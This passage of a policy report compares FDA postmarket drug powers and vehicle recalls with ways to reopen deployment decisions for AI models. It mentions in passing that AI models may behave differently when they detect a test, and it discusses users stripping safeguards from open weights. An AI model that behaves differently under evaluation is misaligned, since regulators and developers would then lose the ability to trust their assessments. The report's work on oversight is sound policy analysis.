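| Restricted-use programme | The FDA must determine that restrictions are necessary for the benefits to outweigh the risks |
| Withdrawal | The FDA must find that the evidence no longer supports the approval, or that another legal ground applies |
| Immediate suspension | The health secretary must find an imminent hazard, and the company can contest it afterwards |

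Reports of harm have the strictest timetable. Under eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a company has 15 calendar days to report a serious, unexpected reaction. Serious reactions include death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the label does not list it. The company reports most other reactions every quarter for three years and then every year. A report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, so a company can report early without conceding a lawsuit. If it fails to report, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

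Doctors and patients can report too, though US law mostly doesn't require them to. On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for viewing these reports. RAPS says it will replace separate databases for drugs, vaccines and other products.

To interpret reports of illness among a drug's users, the FDA needs to know how many people took the drug and how many would have fallen ill anyway. The Sentinel System helps by analysing insurance claims. Congress ordered the FDA to build such a system in 2007, and FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* dates its full-scale operation to 2016, when it covered at least 100 million people. The organisations that hold the data keep them, run the FDA's queries and return the results. The FDA can then compare, for example, the rate of heart attacks among users of two painkillers. But claims show what insurers paid for, and usually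 contain little information about smoking, diet or medicines bought without a prescription.

If reports and databases cannot answer a question about a serious risk, the FDA can require the company to investigate. According to FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011), the agency must find that reports and active surveillance will not be enough before it requires a study, such as a comparison of medical records. Before it requires a clinical trial, in which researchers assign treatments to patients, it must find that a study will not be enough. The company must give a timetable and report on its progress.

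Such requirements are common, so the FDA approves most new drugs while some questions about them are still unanswered. Of the 110 new drugs and biologics it approved from 2009 through 2012, 97 had at least one requirement at the time of approval, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*.

### Changing the label, restricting use and ending the approval

Until 2007 the FDA could ask a company to add a warning to a drug's label but had no express power to order one. Negotiations were often long, and the agency had "few tools at its disposal" to end them, according to FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013). It could threaten to withdraw the drug's approval, but that would have hurt patients who benefited from it.

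The current procedure has a deadline for each step. After the FDA sends a letter with its proposed wording, the company has 30 days to submit a new label or explain why it disagrees. The two sides then have up to 30 days for discussion, and the FDA has 15 days after that to issue an order. The company must submit the ordered wording within 15 days or appeal within five. If both sides use all their time and the FDA grants no extension, the company submits the new wording 90 days after the first letter.

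The law's definition of new safety information includes a new analysis of existing data. A researcher who finds a pattern in ten-year-old trial results can therefore supply grounds for a new warning, even if no patient has had a reaction since. This definition avoids some of the disputes over what counts as new that arise under the Clean Air Act.

When a warning is not enough, the FDA can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), which may limit who can prescribe or dispense a drug and on what conditions. The REMS for the acne drug isotretinoin, which causes severe birth defects, requires pregnancy tests for women who take it. The disputed conditions on mifepristone are also part of a REMS. The U.S. Code allows the FDA to require a REMS after approval based on new safety information, and the company then normally has 120 days to propose one.

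The FDA must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it withdraws a drug's approval. The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), as amended, allows withdrawal if the evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, or if new evidence, considered together with the old, shows that the drug is "not shown to be safe". The second ground lets the FDA withdraw an approval because the case for the drug's safety no longer holds, without proving that the drug is dangerous. The new evidence can come from test methods that did not exist at the time of approval. The Act separately allows withdrawal for a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works.

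Under the act, the health secretary "shall" withdraw approval after making one of these findings, but there is no deadline for deciding whether the evidence justifies a finding. The drug stays on sale until someone decides. So in practice, this part of the law works much like a power to reopen an approval, although it is worded as a duty.

In an emergency the secretary can suspend an approval immediately and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary cannot delegate the decision to suspend. In the best-known example, in 1977, Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. More often, a company agrees to stop selling its drug. eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* lets the FDA ask the company to give up its right to a hearing, and the agency then publishes a summary of both sides'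 reasons.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. It appealed mainly because it was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In June 2000 Merck gave the agency the results of a trial of about 8,000 patients. Half took Vioxx and half took naproxen, an older drug. The Vioxx group had fewer serious stomach problems but at least four times as many heart attacks.

The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or, as Merck argued, naproxen was preventing them. FDA advisers discussed the results in February 2001, and in September the agency warned Merck about playing down the heart risk in its marketing. The drug's label did not describe the results until April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received them.

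Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial testing whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. This trial did have a placebo group, and patients on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those on placebo. By the time of the withdrawal, roughly 20 million Americans had taken the drug. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the increased risk seen in trials to the general population of users, so the estimate depends on how similar trial patients were to those users.

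The 2007 law, which Congress passed partly in response to Vioxx, would have helped by letting the FDA force a decision on the label in about three months and require a trial to find out which drug explained the difference in heart attacks. But the trial would still have taken years. To protect patients in the meantime, the agency would still have had to restrict a popular drug on ambiguous evidence, and even without the law it could have tried to withdraw the approval under the "not shown to be safe" standard.

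### Makena and the promise of later proof

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign that it is reasonably likely to help, such as a shrinking tumour. The company normally has to confirm the benefit in a later trial. Patients get the drug sooner, but they take it before anyone has confirmed that it works.

In February 2011, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection intended to prevent premature birth. In a trial of 463 women with a previous premature birth, 37% of those given the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The FDA wanted a second trial to establish whether the babies were healthier.

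The company announced in March 2019 that that trial, of about 1,700 women, had failed. About 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies of treated women did no better. In October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal, and a year later the agency's drug centre proposed it. Covis, which by then owned Makena, demanded a hearing. It argued that most women in the second trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth than those in the first. At the hearing in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market. The FDA withdrew approval on 6 April 2023, more than four years after the trial's failure became public.

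The FDA approved Makena on the understanding that Covis or its predecessors would confirm the drug's benefit. When the trial failed, the FDA had to build a case for removal while sales continued. The company gained from every month of delay, even though its evidence had weakened.

In December 2022 Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and it must set the trial's conditions by the date of approval. Companies must report on progress about every six months, and failing to conduct a trial with due diligence violates the law. A shorter procedure replaces the formal hearing. The company gets notice, an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a chance to appeal in writing. The public can also comment. Congress did not set a deadline for the FDA's final decision.

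Late trials were common before the reform. The health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Many of the others were recent approvals whose trials were not yet due.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 33 later received full approval, 11 left the market, and eight had not changed status. The FDA took at least one later safety action on 36 of the 52 drugs, usually adding a new warning.

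Full approval does not always mean that patients live longer or feel better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. The FDA had converted 63% of them to full approval, but only 43% of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. These approvals predate the 2022 reform, so the figures cannot show whether the reform has made trials faster or more informative.

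### Expiry dates in Europe

The European Union relies more on fixed deadlines. A new medicine's authorisation lasts five years, and the company must apply for renewal with an updated file at least nine months before it expires. Regulators then reassess the balance of benefits and risks. After one renewal, the authorisation is usually valid indefinitely, but regulators can instead grant one more five-year term if safety concerns justify it.

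A single renewal comes before much of the evidence is available. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that, in an older American study, half of the new boxed warnings appeared within seven years of a drug's introduction and half later. In 2023 the European Commission proposed making most new authorisations unlimited from the start.

The EU would still require periodic safety reports. Companies generally submit these every six months for a medicine's first two years on sale, every year for the next two and every three years after that, although regulators can set a different schedule. Each report reviews the medicine's benefits as well as its risks. The intervals lengthen because regulators expect to learn most in the early years.

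Conditional authorisations, the nearest European equivalent of accelerated approval, must be renewed every year. In principle, a company that cannot supply the missing evidence loses its authorisation without the regulator having to start a withdrawal case, but the process can be slow. In September 2023, the European Medicines Agency's experts recommended against renewing the authorisation for Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because later studies had not confirmed that it worked. The drug stayed available for another 18 months, until the authorisation ended in March 2025 after re-examinations and a request from the European Commission to reconsider.

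Regulators can also open a review at any time. In a referral, a member state or the Commission asks the agency to assess a medicine or a class of medicines, and the outcome applies across the EU. In May 2024 the agency's safety committee recommended suspending medicines that contained the same hormone as Makena, about a year after the French regulator had asked for a review. The committee cited a possible cancer risk in people exposed before birth and evidence that the hormone did not prevent premature birth. These were older medicines without annual renewals, so regulators had not been required to reassess them after the 2019 trial failed.

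### What carries over to AI

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering a process in which AI models would be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Most of the debate that followed was about approval before release. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that delay can kill. Its example is the beta blocker propranolol, which the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978.

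That objection is much weaker against what drug regulators do after approval, because monitoring a model already on sale does not delay its benefits. The same essay also accepts that government should respond quickly to concrete threats. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, calls drug surveillance the right structural model for monitoring their capabilities. It argues that regulation should cover the system as people use it, not as approved at release. It also proposes that the regulator collect the reports, since a company may have reasons to withhold them. The survey draws on banking and aviation too, and concludes that none of the three fits AI exactly.

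The American standard for withdrawing a drug's approval would work well for AI, because AI tests improve quickly and models may behave differently when they detect a test. Under a rule like the FDA's, a regulator could reopen an approval because of a better test, even if the model had not changed. The regulator would only have to prove that the developer's original evidence no longer showed the model was safe, not that the model was dangerous.

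An AI law could also copy the rule that a report is not an admission of fault. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends reporting of harmful events as a starting point for regulation and notes that some existing systems encourage reporting by accepting anonymous or confidential reports.

In the EU and UK, a company can make minor changes to an approved medicine by notifying the regulator, but it needs approval for major ones. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests a similar system for AI models if they ever need approval before release. Defining a major change would be harder for a model than for a medicine, because a small amount of extra training can remove a safeguard, while a large update may affect only the model's tone.

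### Where the comparison fails

A drug's molecule stays the same, so reports from 2020 and 2026 are about the same substance. AI developers update the weights of some models almost weekly, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A hundred reports collected over a year might concern dozens of versions, and the faulty one may already be out of use. For each report, regulators would need to know which version, tools and safeguards were in use. Being able to change a model also makes repairs easier. A developer can sometimes fix a hosted model in a day, whereas Merck could not remove the heart risk from Vioxx.

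Drugs also reach most patients through doctors, who are trained to notice harm and have somewhere to report it. Most AI users have no such intermediary. Even in hospitals, Price's *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* points out, errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. If an attacker uses a model to break into a company, the victim may never learn that a model was involved, and the attacker will not report it. The developer may have logs of the attacker's requests, which would tell it more than a drug company knows about its customers, but it also has a commercial interest in how people interpret those logs.

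Exposure to a drug is fairly easy to count. Suppose two million people take a drug and 40 have a certain reaction, or 20 per million. If the usual rate in similar people is five per million, the drug deserves investigation. Suppose instead that attackers use the invented model Heron in 40 break-ins. The authority could divide by the number of users, requests or hours of work by agents, and each would give a different estimate of the risk. None of these totals would include the customers of a water utility who were harmed without ever using Heron. If the model's weights were public, the authority could not count its users at all.

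Carpenter and Ezell add that regulators often cannot assign even rough probabilities to the harms of frontier AI, and that these harms may spread from one system or person to others. A drug's side effects mostly stay with the patient who took it, so a regulator can tolerate a few cases while it gathers data. That approach would be reckless if the first case could be a catastrophe. They also note that many different actors develop and deploy an AI system, so it may be unclear who should be held responsible for a fault. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that FDA-style rules fit particular applications better than the general-purpose models underneath them, because a regulator can test whether a product is safe and effective for a stated use.

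The drug timetable is also too slow for AI. Models often stay on the market for only 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, while the first safety event in the study by Downing and colleagues came after a median of 4.2 years. AI evidence can accumulate much faster, since a popular model has millions of users within days, but a three-year confirmatory study would still come too late to help with most models. Deadlines for AI reports and studies would have to be in days or months, and findings about one model would need to count in decisions about its successor.

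The FDA also has leverage that no American AI regulator has. The AI Now Institute explains that the agency's power drops once a drug is on sale, but manufacturers still have a strong reason to cooperate because they will need its approval for their next product. A US AI developer can release its next model without permission. If Congress required AI companies to report harms and complete studies after release but did not require approval beforehand, it would need to back those duties with penalties large enough to matter to the companies.

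## How do recalls work for software that nobody approved first?

American carmakers don't need permission to release a new vehicle either. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, they certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks some of those claims afterwards. Safety therefore depends heavily on what manufacturers must do after the sale. Their main duty is to recall unsafe vehicles, which means correcting or removing those that people already have.

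Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, went into service this way. Tesla told NHTSA that the vehicle met every applicable standard and began carrying customers in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The agency opened an audit the same day, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). It is examining Tesla's data and how far the company relied on its own judgement that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

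### The duty to recall

A recall normally begins when the manufacturer determines that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. The manufacturer then has five working days to report the defect to NHTSA. It must then notify owners, generally within 60 days, and repair the vehicle free of charge, replace it or refund its price. If the repair isn't ready, the manufacturer warns owners first and sends a second notice later.

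The five days start when the company reaches a conclusion, not when the first failure occurs, so a company that is slow to reach one gains time. NHTSA can argue that the company should have known sooner. In 2014 General Motors paid a $35 million penalty for reporting faulty ignition switches late, although some of its employees had known about the problem for years.

NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative, using complaints, crash reports and news stories. If it finds a defect, it usually presses the company to recall the vehicles voluntarily. If the company refuses, the agency can publish its evidence, hear the company's reply and order a recall. The company can then fight the order in court, where the government has to prove the defect. This is a heavier burden than the FDA bears when it withdraws a drug because the evidence no longer shows that the drug is safe.

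Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate, and the agency must by law grant or deny the petition within 120 days. Four of the ten newest entries in NHTSA's investigations database on 19 November 2026 came from petitions. In one, the petitioner alleges that Ford knew why some of its engines were failing and released a software patch without announcing a recall. NHTSA received that petition on 13 June and opened a file to consider it on 23 October, 132 days later, when the deadline for a decision had already passed.

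The manufacturer no longer has to repair a vehicle free of charge if the first buyer bought it more than 15 years before the recall notice. If a defect comes to light in a car's twentieth year, the company must still report it and warn the owner, but it can charge for the repair. Congress thus limited manufacturers' costs for old vehicles but left the question of their safety open. An AI law could similarly let developers stop patching a very old model but still require them to warn anyone using it.

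### Tesla's Autopilot

A software update can count as a recall. In 2021 Tesla sent its cars an update that helped Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, respond to the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, without filing a recall. NHTSA asked why. In a letter quoted by the Tesla news site Teslarati, it reminded the company that manufacturers must start a recall when they determine that their vehicles contain safety defects. If manufacturers could send an unreported update instead of filing a recall, the agency might never learn about the defect or check that the update had fixed it.

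NHTSA had begun investigating Autopilot that August. The system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes. The agency excluded 489 because it lacked data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Another 111 cars left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and 145 left it on slippery surfaces. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for the confidence the system inspired. It linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes.

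NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023, according to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). On 12 December Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles and promised better warnings and controls. It could send the remedy to the cars over the internet, so nobody had to visit a garage. But this saved little time overall, because the recall came 28 months after the investigation opened.

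On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query, a new investigation into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates for problems that appeared related without including them in the recall. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that, in tests with the car's driver-facing camera covered, the agency found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

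The 20 crashes are weak evidence on their own, because even a good remedy would not prevent every crash among two million cars. The camera test is stronger evidence, but it covers only one condition.

Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) states that 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, had the update by January 2026. That figure does not measure whether drivers now pay attention. NHTSA began examining the remedy more than two and a half years ago and does not appear to have published a conclusion.

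### Cruise loses its permit

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Unlike federal law, California law requires a permit for driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later and filed a recall of 950 vehicles on 7 November.

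Cruise estimated that, without the new software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise would have needed about 30 million miles without such a crash to be 95% confident that the rate was below one per 10 million miles (by the rule of three), and its driverless cars had covered about five million. Even a cautious regulator could hardly have required enough driving before launch to find this fault.

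The permit let the state halt the service before anyone had diagnosed the defect. A recall starts with a diagnosis and depends on the company being candid. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

### Waymo's repeated recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns its driverless fleet, so it has no other owners to notify and can update or restrict every vehicle itself. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has similar control.

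| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | New software, installed before the filing |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | New software, installed before the filing |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Could drive into floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars could drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Freeway restrictions, then new software |
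| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | New software, installed before the filing |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school-bus fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. A one-time approval of the earlier software would not have revealed the fault.

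The first known incident occurred on 22 September. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo had new software in every affected car by 17 November, but its safety board did not decide on a recall until 2 December. Its chief safety officer said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better", Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. The recall came too late to speed up the repair, but it put on public record what had gone wrong and when Waymo said it had fixed the problem, which let the regulator check Waymo's account.

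On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query because most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The NTSB, a federal board that investigates transport accidents, is separately examining incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026.

The fact that most of the incidents came after the repair is weaker evidence against it than it may seem, because the fault had existed for about two months before the repair and NHTSA opened its query nearly a year after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before and 30 in the twelve months after. Sixty per cent would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen by three-quarters, but the repair would still have been incomplete. Waymo replies that it has had no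 citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), but a lack of citations doesn't show that its cars have obeyed the law.

The freeway problem is a clearer case of a remedy that did not last. In April 2026 Waymo reviewed six incidents in which its cars had driven past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. It restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives 16–29 June as the dates of the software update and 25 June as the date freeway trips began to resume.

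Waymo cars entered closed lanes in 11 more incidents between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic. California called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It filed its two November recalls within days of the ban (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

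Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the company temporarily restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on 20 April 2026, the same day one of its empty cars drove into floodwater. Passengers elsewhere kept their service. Such narrow limits make particular sense if Waymo is right that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, because halting the whole fleet would put some passengers back in more dangerous cars. But a temporary limit can also reduce the pressure to find a permanent remedy. When NHTSA acknowledged the flood recall, it told Waymo to file an amended report describing a permanent remedy.

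Companies and regulators need to re-examine repairs as well as products. In three of its ten newest investigations in November, NHTSA was checking whether earlier recalls had worked. One concerned Ford Maverick pickups whose rear-view cameras reportedly still froze after a software update meant to prevent it.

### Medical software has a review and recalls

Medical software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment usually needs the FDA's permission before it goes on sale in the United States, though some low-risk products are exempt. Most AI devices get that permission through clearance, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That often requires no new clinical trial.

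The FDA sorts recalls by the harm they are meant to prevent. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have a remote chance of causing serious harm. Class III covers products unlikely to cause any harm. Most recalls are voluntary, but the agency can order one when serious harm or death is reasonably probable. A recalled device may stay in the hospital if a software update or new instructions to doctors are enough to address the problem.

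Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. They have five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days. These reports give the regulator evidence that does not depend on the manufacturer, and few AI systems outside medicine are covered by an equivalent duty.

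Products reviewed before sale can still be recalled early. Lee and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) matched 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation, and the researchers suggested that the clearance route might miss early failures.

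The study supports close monitoring in the first year, but the 43% probably overstates how early faults appear, because the FDA had authorised many of the devices too recently for later recalls to have happened. A recall of an AI-enabled device may also concern its hardware or ordinary software. The study could not show whether clinical tests would have prevented the recalls, since devices with and without such tests may differ in other ways.

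### Approving changes in advance

AI developers update their products often, and a full review of each update would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has let a device maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them and how it will control their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

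Suppose a program looks for strokes on brain scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan might allow the company to retrain it for a third make and release the new version only if it still finds at least 92% of strokes in a test on 1,000 new scans. A version that also looked for tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

The UK has no formal system for such plans yet, though its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports them. The agency explored their limits at a February 2026 workshop, described in *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. Participants thought that a plan should not cover changes that raise a device's risk class or that the company cannot monitor. They also warned that many small updates, each harmless alone, could add up to a different product, but they did not settle how much change should trigger a new assessment.

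The workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the agency tests its rules on real products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products, including TORTUS, which listens to medical appointments and drafts notes. A guardrail against attempts to manipulate TORTUS worked in simulation but had no significant effect in real use, because real users were not trying to manipulate it. About 39% of real-world notes showed functions outside the product's intended purpose without active guardrails, and about 20% still did with them. These results come from the maker's own case study of one product, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

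The Airlock also found that doctors may check a tool's output less carefully once it has proved reliable. An approval that relies on human oversight can therefore become unsound even if the software never changes. The agency notes that its monitoring rules assume changes in a device's performance are discrete and detectable, usually through an incident. A slow decline in doctors' attention might never cause an incident that triggers a review. A regulator could instead require periodic checks of how long doctors spend reviewing notes and how much they edit them.

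Change plans would suit an AI developer's own updates, such as a new filter or a retrained version. They would not have helped with the hypothetical model Heron, because its danger came from someone else's agent program.

### What a recall can reach in AI

A developer that hosts its model can patch it, restrict it or restore an earlier version within hours, though the GPT-4o rollback took about a day. Customers don't have to install anything, so a hosted model is easier to correct than even Tesla's cars, more than 23,000 of which still lacked the Autopilot update after two years. Showing that the correction works is harder, as Tesla and Waymo both found.

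Open weights are harder to recall because users can keep and copy the files. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, but other users put copies back online. Even when a developer publishes a safer version, users don't have to switch to it, and attackers have good reason not to.

A recall could still reach some users of an open model. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, and an authority could order those companies to stop offering a model. Websites could remove the files, and the makers of vulnerable software could fix the flaws that the model exploits. The EU's AI Act gives authorities recall powers, but they cannot retrieve the files from every private computer. Publishing the weights therefore makes much of a deployment decision final in practice,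 even if the law allows authorities to reopen it.

A simple calculation shows what this implies for review before release. Let q be the chance that a review misses a dangerous ability, and h the harm that misuse of that ability would cause each month. If the developer of a hosted model can stop the misuse after t months, the expected harm is:

q × h × t

If nobody can stop it, the harm continues for L months, until the model no longer gives attackers an advantage:

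q × h × L

If t is one month and L is 24, the open release carries 24 times as much expected harm. To match the hosted release, its review would have to miss such abilities one twenty-fourth as often. These figures are invented, and the real h would differ between the two releases. It could be higher for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. It could also be close to zero if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

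Reviewers should therefore be stricter with an open release when the model would give attackers something new, but they need not be strict with every small open model. They should also test what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the model still fell short of the company's High risk level. Sam Altman had delayed the release for more safety tests, saying that weights cannot be pulled back once they are out.

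The case for openness is also strong. Independent researchers can study an open model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments on an unchanged copy. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. Users can also depend on it because no official or developer can recall it, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access overnight. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The models it considered were much weaker than those of 2026, so its assessment of the risks is now less reliable than its reasoning about the benefits.

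A developer could get some of both by hosting a model for six months before publishing its weights. The developer could still correct any failures that ordinary users discovered in that time. However, the delay would hold back researchers and smaller companies, and hosted use would not show what people could do by retraining the model. The delay would also achieve little if a developer in another country had already published an equally capable model.

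## What do AI companies' safety policies promise about models already released?

A developer can restrict or withdraw a model on its own servers within hours, but it may not have promised to do so. Its main public promises about severe risks are in its safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These three frameworks deal mostly with whether to release a new model.

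| Framework | What starts a new assessment | Are released models covered? | Who decides | Restriction or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Three to six months since the last report, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | Yes, in every report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Possible, though the company promises to maintain some safeguards |
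| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain in ability, or a significant change in how a model is deployed | When their deployment changes | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Possible, and the board may reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Regular tests of its most powerful models | Through monitoring after release | Internal governance bodies | Possible, if the company thinks monitoring shows a need |

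Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available model and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide how it affects deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors.

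Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. New evidence about a model already on sale does not trigger this requirement. If Anthropic had made the invented model Heron and published a Risk Report on 1 September, nine days before the university team's demonstration, the policy would not require another report until 1 March.

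Anthropic's firmest promise about released models is to keep its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now, so it would have to repair or replace a filter that stopped working. The company's safety policy has no separate threshold for hacking, the Fable 5 ability that worried officials. Anthropic's June commitments to the Commerce Department cover some of that gap but are separate from the policy.

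OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment if the company publishes a model's weights, lets customers retrain the model or adds significant new features. This requirement would cover some of the ways a released model becomes more dangerous. It is less suited to cases where the model stays the same but the evidence changes, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol after the Hugging Face break-in.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, before it releases a model that has reached one of the company's danger thresholds. The company may update the safety case and the safeguards if monitoring after release shows a need, and it sends material updates back to the governance body. This provision comes closest to reopening a decision because of new evidence, but the company decides whether an update is needed.

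### From a fourfold rise to a scheduled report

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, used more mechanical triggers, requiring the company to test a model every three months and whenever effective computing power rose fourfold. Effective computing power combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods, so tripling both is a ninefold rise, in an example from version 3.4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind started with similar rules, set at twofold and sixfold rises respectively, and later dropped them.

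A rule triggered by the amount of computing used in training makes a company test a large new model before anyone knows what it can do, but it does little once training ends. Heron's weights did not change between March and September, so such a rule would never have required a second review.

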